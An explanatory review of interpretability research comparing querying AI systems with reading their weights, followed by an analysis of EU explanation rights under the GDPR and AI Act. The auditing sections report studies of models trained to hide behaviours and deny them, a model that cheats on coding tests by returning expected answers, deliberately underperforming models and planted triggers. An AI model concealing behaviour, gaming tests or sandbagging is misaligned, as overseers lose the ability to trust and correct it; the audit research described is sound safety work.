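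Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had already compared the two kinds of access on networks trained with simulated patients. They had planted a relationship in most of these networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a printed list of weights and no calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three attempts. With a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the calculator provided only the network's predictions.

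One of their networks had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated the risk for that group. Astra identified the group in all six attempts in which it had a calculator, including three in which it didn't have the network's weights.

A network's weights fully determine what it does, but working out its behavior from them takes a lot of arithmetic. An observer who can do that arithmetic can also run the network, which is often an easier way to find out how it behaves. These networks had at most 20 inputs and their outputs changed smoothly, which made them easy to explore with queries. The result may not carry over to systems with thousands of inputs.

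### What an observer can read from weights alone

Reading a network's weights can still work when the observer has no way to calculate. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network should send requests that break any of four rules to a physicist and the rest to automated planning. Given the weights and the written rules, Opus correctly described the flaw in 16 of 18 faulty networks.

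Questioning was quicker than reading the weights, which could take tens of minutes. With at most 150 made-up requests per network, Opus found a flaw of each main kind in two to three minutes. Reading was also less reliable for showing that nothing was wrong. Opus cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers forcing a verdict. The stroke audits had a similar problem, so neither kind of access makes it easy for an AI observer to declare a system sound.

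How much an observer can read from a network's weights also depends on how the network got them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra had written the network's weights directly, following a strategy it had planned. Astra and Opus each translated the weights back into a short program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Each program is an exact decompositional explanation, like the lender's points table.

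Networks that had learned by trial and error were much harder to interpret. For one trained on a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly inferred that there were nine holes arranged in a square and named the game. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose a separate action to hit it. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could usually tell where things were on the board but missed most of the rules.

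A language model can also seem better at reading a network's weights than it is if it recognises the data the network learned. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that a language model reading the weights of small image networks relied partly on recognising well-known data sets. When a network had learned one of those data sets with the labels rearranged, the language model still did the arithmetic correctly but got the class names wrong.

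### Writing a rule from ten answers

Access to a system's internals should help most when an observer can ask only a few questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a secret decision tree. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. Each description has ten facts, such as price, colour and horsepower, and the secret tree uses one to four of them.

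The observer receives ten randomly chosen descriptions with the model's answers. One language model, GPT-5.1, writes the simplest rule that fits them, and another, GPT-4.1, applies it to the other 90. The score is the share of the model's answers that the rule predicts correctly. This is a forward simulation test in which the surrogate is a written rule.

Suppose the secret rule is "buy if the price is under $50,000". The model might approve five of the ten cars, all under $42,000, and reject the other five, all over $57,000. An irrelevant fact with two equally likely values, such as black or white paint, would separate the two groups perfectly only about once in 500 tries, so the observer can be fairly sure that price matters. The exact threshold is less certain, because any price between $42,000 and $57,000 fits the answers.

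A rule that uses four facts is much harder to recover than a rule that uses one. Its tree has 16 leaves, and ten cars can cover at most ten of them. Observers who had only the ten answers correctly predicted 94.4 percent of new answers when the tree used one fact, but 57.2 percent when it used four.

Zhong and colleagues also controlled whether the models could explain their answers. They trained some models to give the true reasons for each answer and others to give false reasons, based on facts that the tree didn't use. A third group of models had no training in giving reasons. Some observers could ask for reasons by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Others got the output of one internal tool instead. The table gives the percentage of new answers that observers predicted correctly.

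| Added to the ten answers | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A *sparse autoencoder* separates a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers label with short descriptions. *Circuit tracing* follows how such features influence one another on the way to the output. Neither reliably improved on the ten answers alone.

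Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when those reasons were true. When the reasons were missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. RelP's advantage was about 10 points when observers had only three answers, and it shrank as they got more answers.

A *gradient* measures how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if its internal representation of a word changed slightly. So ten answers with gradients contain hints about many questions the observer never asked. An outsider could get some of the same information by changing one fact at a time and querying the model again. Observers in this experiment couldn't choose their questions, so the result may overstate how much gradients would help an auditor who can. Zhong and colleagues suggest this kind of adaptive questioning as a next step.

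### A limit on what an inside look can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

D is the record of questions and answers, V is the system's stated reasons, and W is the internal tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the system's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the information in brackets. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the amount, in nats, that W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 nats when yes and no are equally likely.

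The difference can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The upper limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so learning W can raise its accuracy by no more than the average change in the probability of "yes". The inequality bounds that change using the amount of information in W.

For example, a tool that reveals 0.005 nats of information can improve an observer's predictions by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If an outsider has already tested all 32 profiles on the lender's model, they can predict every decision, so the information term is zero and the points table can't improve their predictions. If they have tested only 20, the table gives them the other 12 decisions.

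The limit on how much a tool can improve accuracy is loose when the tool reveals a lot. If an observer would otherwise be guessing between two equally likely answers, the limit for a tool that fully reveals the answer is 59 percentage points, but accuracy can rise by at most 50, from 50% to 100%.

The limit on what inside access can add also applies only to ideal predictors. A real observer may overlook something in the ten answers, and a tool that draws attention to it could help without adding any new information. A confusing tool could make the observer's predictions worse. Researchers therefore still have to test whether a particular tool helps a particular observer.

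### Seeing a concept but not its effect

Most internal tools did badly in the car scenario because they detected which facts the model represented, not which affected its answer. Zhong and colleagues compared each tool's importance scores with the secret trees. Whether the tree used a fact accounted for 56 percent of the variation in RelP's scores, 19 percent for ordinary gradients, and at most about 2 percent for the other tools they analysed. One tool's scores depended mostly on which fact it was scoring, whether or not the tree used that fact.

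*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in language models with no planted behaviour. The paper introduced CHIVE, a system in which an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers and whose two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

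The researchers turned thousands of these edits into a prediction test. An AI observer read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a true case if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false case if the change was 15 points or less.

Some observers could also use one of three tools that read the target's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing text. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, one that describes activations in ordinary sentences, and one that answers questions about them. Observers did no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two target models and with observers from three AI companies.

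The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but not the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes sentences stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. Otherwise the observer had to guess the cause, and the conversation already provided much of the evidence that the tools did.

The test excluded tools that can change a model's internal activity. This restriction is fair for this test, because an observer with such tools could almost run the edit instead of predicting its effect, but it also removes one of the main advantages of inside access. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can query the model could try the edit. They see the test as a substitute for harder questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

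One experiment tested whether a model has useful inside access to itself. Two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, were trained to predict how edits would change their own answers. Each model predicted its own changes no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either drew on private knowledge of its own workings.

### Models that hide what they do

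Questioning might fail when a system conceals its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing the regulation of AI, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

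With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. Outside tools that had a second language model write many varied prompts did best, raising success to between 52 and 58 percent. Internal tools did worse, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger kind.

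Most chatbot users do not have the access these outside tools require to force the first words of a reply, make the model continue raw text, or have it write the user's next message. The result for ordinary chat therefore better indicates what the public could discover. An independent auditor would need the company's permission to use the other methods.

Inside tools can help with models like these because further training often leaves traces. A concept that appears in a model's activations but not in the prompt is a clue to what the model learned. For one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features about governing AI, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the outside tools succeeded in 15. Karvonen and colleagues think their own tools failed because behaviour that nobody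 planted usually depends on something already in the prompt, so no concept from outside the prompt stands out.

Other evidence favours looking inside. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which investigators who couldn't look inside the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. In another experiment, Minder and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after further training, and identified the subject of that training more accurately than they could by prompting the model.

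The benefit of looking inside can also depend on which behaviour the observer is trying to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions and gave an AI auditor three tools for examining the models' internals, in addition to queries. All three helped it find biases about race, but one made it worse at finding biases about age.

Some of the weak results for internal tools may come from how the investigator used them. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about programming contests, but the investigator, Haiku, asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The researchers call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest parts of it may shrink as AI investigators improve.

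Looking inside a system can also raise suspicion without explaining what is wrong. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models but no way to run them. One model had learned to produce gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. Astra picked the faulty model in all 10 attempts when the researchers had included this behaviour throughout training, and in 7 of 10, which could be luck, when they had added it at the end. It never found the keyword or worked out what the faulty model did.

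### What prediction tests leave out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions. These can cover both a system's outputs and what happens when someone changes one of its parts. The tests in *Pando* and CHIVE cover only outputs, which favours questioning a system over looking inside it, because a query measures an output directly.

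The lender's three rules match its points table on all 32 profiles, so both would get a perfect score in such a test. But if the lender lowers its cut-off and approves anyone with more than 7 points instead of more than 9, the table shows that the applicants who benefit are those with no steady income who have a clean record, savings and no large debt, because they score 8. The three rules can't show this because they describe only decisions under the old cut-off. An outsider would have to wait for the change and start querying again.

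Questioning can also miss rare triggers. Suppose the lender's form has a box for an eight-character referral code, and one code always leads to approval. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are about 2.8 trillion codes. An outsider who submitted a million forms a day for a thousand years would probably still miss it. Someone who can read the lender's program could find the line that checks the code.

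A trigger in a neural network can be hard to find from inside too. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a trigger in three of their radiotherapy networks. These networks should have sent a request to a physicist if it named a structure missing from the patient's scan, but they let many such requests through when the treatment volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. When the researchers drew requests evenly from the possible volumes, with a missing structure in one request out of five, only about 1 in 400 met both conditions. A set of 150 requests drawn this way would have about a 31 percent chance of including at least one that met both.

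Opus found the trigger in one of the three networks by reading the weights and in a different one by choosing its own queries. In the second case, the range of volumes it reported was 4.5 times too wide. A program detected all three faulty networks almost instantly by running about 400,000 requests through each and comparing the answers with the written rules. This method works only if someone has written down what the system should do, which is rarely possible for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite proofs that someone can hide a trigger so well that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal it.

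No outsider has the access needed to repair a network. Opus removed the flaw from all 16 networks whose flaws it had found, changing a median of 3 out of 433 numbers, and 14 of these repairs left every correct decision unchanged. The firm could also retrain a faulty network on correctly labelled requests without understanding the network. This repaired all 18 networks in seconds but changed nearly every number in them, which is much harder for a physicist to check than three changes.

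Even small repairs need testing. Some of Opus's repairs used numbers so large that they caused errors in the low-precision arithmetic that computers often use to run networks quickly. In most of these cases, the repaired network passed every request to automated planning, including the ones that needed a physicist.

Other attempts at repair went worse. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise one group's risk score by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In all three attempts without a calculator or a stated margin of error, it added 0.8 to every patient's score, which minimized the largest error but left the bias in place. When it had both a calculator and a stated margin, it raised the group's score by almost 1.5 but also shifted other patients' scores by about 0.2 on average. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading and editing networks, likewise found that language models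 still lack the precision to fix a fault without damaging something else.

### Combining the two approaches

An investigator with full access can start from outside and look inside only where the first surrogate fails. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik's *CGXplain* does this for neural networks:

1. Fit a short set of rules to the network's inputs and outputs.
2. Mark the cases where the rules and the network disagree.
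3. Search each hidden layer for patterns that predict these disagreements.
4. Translate each pattern into a rule about the original inputs, and keep it only if it raises fidelity.

The first step alone gives a pedagogical explanation. The other steps add decompositional evidence, and if that evidence doesn't help, the investigator still has the original rules. Hemker and colleagues compared the two versions on five data sets.

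| Data set | Fidelity from inputs and outputs | Fidelity after using hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic logic problem | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Particle physics | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| FICO credit | 91.1% | 92.4% |

Using the hidden layers did not help on the synthetic problem, where the network was very accurate, and helped most on the credit data, where it was right only a little over 70 percent of the time. Hemker and colleagues conclude that decompositional methods are worth the extra computing time mainly on harder tasks. The gains are small, though, and on three of the five data sets they are no larger than the variation between runs. The average number of rules for the credit data also rose from 3.6 to 5.1, so the extra rules may account for some of the improvement there.

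A decompositional method can also do worse than a pedagogical one. ECLAIRE, an earlier program that extracts rules from hidden layers, produced 161 rules for the credit data, with a fidelity of only 66.5 percent. On the particle physics data, it produced about 392 rules, which matched the network less often than the five rules that Hemker and colleagues fitted from outside. Access to the hidden layers can therefore matter less than how well a program turns the evidence in them into rules.

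Inside access helped much more when Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that match parentheses, because they could use the internal states to choose which strings to test. The AI investigator discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in a similar way, using the internal features to identify a possible topic and the model's answers to confirm the behaviour.

Methods like CGXplain need the weights only while they search for rules. The finished rules refer to the system's inputs, so a firm could run the search privately and publish the rules for outsiders to test with ordinary queries.

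## Can a model of the model satisfy a right to explanation without revealing trade secrets?

Suppose the refused applicant in the loan example lives in the European Union and asks the lender for an explanation. EU law entitles them to one, but it also gives some protection to the lender's trade secrets, which could include the scoring model. Edwards and Veale proposed surrogates in 2017 as a way to respect both interests. The EU's highest court did not rule on what such an explanation must contain until 2025.

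### What the GDPR requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information unprompted when they collect the data.

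The decisions in question are mainly those that Article 22 covers, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

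The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but don't bind anyone by themselves, so legal scholars disagreed about whether the right existed.

The protection for trade secrets is also in a recital. Recital 63 says the right of access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets and software copyright, but that this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, had a similar right and defence, and Edwards and Veale think the defence probably explains why people rarely used the right.

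### Why a surrogate might protect the secret

Edwards and Veale's argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who can query a system can build a surrogate of it, without seeing its weights or code.
2. A firm can therefore explain its system without disclosing those internals, which gives it less reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy.
3. If a firm lets customers query its model over the internet, outsiders might build a surrogate even if the firm doesn't approve.
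4. A rival can't easily turn the surrogate into a model that performs as well as the original.

The third step depends on the firm. Researchers who studied COMPAS had no way to query it.

Edwards and Veale support the fourth step. They point out that most surrogates explain one person's case, so a rival could rebuild the model only for people similar to those who had received explanations. They also expect a readable surrogate to be less accurate than the original. They suggest that firms could limit how much they reveal to any one person by adapting *differential privacy*, a set of techniques that usually add random noise to answers. Noise would also make the explanations less faithful to the original model.

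Research on copying models weakens this step. Edwards and Veale cite 2016 work on "model stealing" by Tramèr and colleagues, which showed that outsiders could reconstruct models of the kind Google and Amazon offer as online services. More recently, the TRA algorithm made exact copies of decision trees from queries alone. A firm that sells unlimited queries may therefore protect little by withholding a surrogate, but if a firm allows no queries, a surrogate gives outsiders information they couldn't otherwise get.

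A rival may also be satisfied with a slightly worse copy. For example, anyone who obtained Craven and Shavlik's heart disease tree would have had most of the network's advantage over ordinary trees without needing any patients' records.

A surrogate of a simple system, such as the lender's model, can reveal a lot. The three rules don't disclose the points, because many different points tables lead to the same decisions, but a rival could use the rules to approve the same people without knowing the points.

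A general description of how a system works could also be a trade secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. If a lender had discovered that an unexpected fact predicts repayment, even a one-line surrogate could reveal the discovery.

A surrogate usually reveals less than the system it copies, but it can reveal nearly as much when the system is simple and the surrogate covers all of it. An explanation of a single refusal reveals much less, so Edwards and Veale's argument is strongest for local explanations. A rival could still learn more by combining many of these explanations.

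### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on Article 15(1)(h) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, even though the assessment that led to the refusal had found the opposite.

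In October 2019, an Austrian court found that D&B had broken the law. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city concluded that D&B had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to disclose scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

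The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, however complicated the process was.

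The CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

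The CJEU held that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

A firm can no longer avoid explaining a decision just by declaring its model secret, but it doesn't have to publish the model either. The trade-secret argument for surrogates is therefore less important than it was in 2017, though a surrogate could still help a firm avoid a dispute over how much to disclose.

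### Does a surrogate describe the procedure "actually applied"?

The CJEU did not discuss surrogates, and lawyers could read its phrase "actually applied" in two ways.

On a strict reading, a surrogate cannot satisfy the duty, because the lender reached its decision by adding up points and never used the three rules that an investigator later fitted to its answers. The judgment gives this reading some support, because the CJEU did not accept the "equal weighting" account as enough. If the actual assessment had produced a different result, D&B also had to explain the difference and how it had reached that result. The CJEU's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how it used them.

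On a looser reading, a good surrogate can be enough. The CJEU rejected the full formula and the full list of steps as explanations, so any acceptable explanation must leave something out. The court asked for principles as well as procedure, and cited official guidelines under which organisations should find simple ways to describe their reasons or criteria. It also suggested explaining how changes to a person's data would affect the result, which concerns only the system's inputs and outputs.

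The looser reading seems to fit the judgment better, but it would not allow every surrogate. The pension rule would fail even with 98 percent fidelity, because it would mislead applicants about which data the lender used. An outsider may not be able to spot this mistake, but the lender knows its own inputs and can restrict the surrogate to them. The lender should also reject a surrogate that gives the wrong answer for the person asking. D&B's account of CK's credit appears to have failed even this test.

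The lender may not need a surrogate to explain one refusal. It can rerun its own model with different answers and tell the applicant that they would have been approved with savings, or without the large debt. Both statements are true of the real system and reveal none of the points. If a system has thousands of inputs, a surrogate can help the firm find changes worth testing, as long as the firm confirms them on the real system before telling the applicant.

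### The AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance among the high-risk areas.

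Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. A surrogate could explain the score but not how the officer used it. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system. If that organisation bought the system from another company and has never seen its internals, a surrogate may be the only general explanation it can produce by itself.

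Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right does. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, also argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because the two laws use similar words and serve similar purposes.

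It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and recruitment now start on 2 December 2027.

The delay covers three sections of Chapter III, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But one of the delayed sections sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose not to delay Article 86, which the amended provisions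 on dates do not mention.

Many people may be unable to use Article 86 even after December 2027, because the Act will cover most high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The current Article 15 continues to apply until the two institutions agree on a text.

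The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a proposed rule that could affect requests for explanations. An organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as when a person sends many similar requests only to cause harm. The rule does not seem to prevent a consumer group from asking many people to request one explanation each and comparing the replies, though a firm might argue that it does.

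### Checking a company's surrogate

A company that chooses its own surrogate can choose one that makes the original algorithm look better than it is. The Vienna court raised a similar concern about explanations in general, warning that if people could not check what they were told, organisations could give them incorrect information and the right would be useless.

One safeguard is to make companies publish how closely their surrogates match the original models for different groups of people, since a high average can hide a poor match for some groups. A lender, for example, should report the figure for refusals separately from the figure for approvals, because refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

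Measuring fidelity by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data, and the GDPR restricts its use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets more organisations use such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Its recital on this use doesn't mention explanations, so a company might be unsure whether testing a surrogate counts as detecting or correcting bias. Fidelity figures also can't show when a surrogate, like the pension rule, matches the lender's decisions for the wrong reasons.

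An auditor with independent query access would catch that mistake, since one well-chosen made-up applicant is enough to disprove the pension rule. Checking a surrogate can also take far fewer queries than building one. If a surrogate were wrong about 2 percent of applicants, 150 random queries would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Bastani and colleagues used thousands of queries for each question in some of their trees. A company could limit an auditor to a few hundred queries, which would make a complicated model hard to copy but still allow a useful check. The limit would do little to protect a simple model like the lender's, because 32 queries are enough to copy all its decisions.

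Companies may object that people would use query access to game the system. Edwards and Veale reply that a system that depends on secrecy may already be too fragile, because people with money and power probably know more about it than everyone else.

With the Vienna expert's list of other people's scores, CK could have checked, without querying the algorithm, whether D&B's account matched its recent results. But past results don't show the separate effects of two inputs that nearly always vary together. The list would also have contained information about other people. The CJEU treats such information like a trade secret, so it must go to the authority or court first.

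A regulator could combine these checks. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential. A company could give the applicant a surrogate and give the authority the real system, and the authority could test the surrogate against it. The Vienna court asked whether an authority or court must verify a firm's explanation in this way. The CJEU's answer requires authorities and courts to balance the competing interests, but does not expressly require them to check that the explanation is accurate.

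This safeguard depends on how carefully officials apply it. The Austrian data protection authority sided with CK from the start, but the City of Vienna accepted D&B's explanation even after a court had found that the company had broken the law.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale doubted that even accurate explanations would give people much power. They compared the right to an explanation with online consent. People are supposed to control their data by agreeing to privacy policies, but in practice they tick a box without reading the policy and cannot negotiate it. They feared a similar "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on individuals to control algorithms although most people lack the time, money and expertise.

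Edwards and Veale thought explanations might be even less useful than consent, because an explanation may mean little even to the most capable reader. An experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues gives some support to their concern about expertise, since almost half the people who tried to join failed a simple test on how to read a surrogate. Edwards and Veale also point out that algorithms often harm whole groups, while data protection law mainly gives rights to individuals. They would put more effort into designing better systems from the start, and into letting regulators and civil society organisations review whole systems instead of relying on challenges to one decision at a time.

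One reply, suggested by the CJEU's reasoning, is that an explanation's main purpose is to help people use their other rights, so it does not have to empower them by itself. BEUC develops this idea for the AI Act, proposing that people be able to request an explanation and, if it suggests a violation, complain to an authority with the power to act. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would burden individuals less.

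BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the purpose of an explanation determines what it must contain. A person with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination needs to know which factors affected the decision. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise problems such as biased data, poor testing or a lack of human oversight. A surrogate might reveal that a system treats two groups differently, but it can't show who supervised the system or how the company tested it.

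BEUC makes a legal argument and gives no evidence that people would use explanations this way. CK's case supports both sides. Her request produced a ruling that now protects people throughout the EU, but few people would persist as long as she did over a contract worth €10 a month. The ruling came more than five years after she had won in an Austrian court, and the CJEU then left the Vienna court to settle the dispute.

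In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas share some of Edwards and Veale's doubts but propose a different kind of explanation. Selbst and Barocas distinguish a model that people can't understand from one whose rules they can follow but see no reason for. Simplified copies help with the first problem, and may be enough to comply with the law, but they don't help with the second. If an accurate copy showed that a lender refused people because of how quickly they filled in the form, applicants would know the rule but not whether it was justified.

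Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge a model's rules by intuition, which works badly for machine learning because its most valuable discoveries are often patterns nobody expected. They therefore want companies to document how they developed a model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. None of this appears in the model's inputs and outputs, so an investigator can't recover it by building a surrogate.
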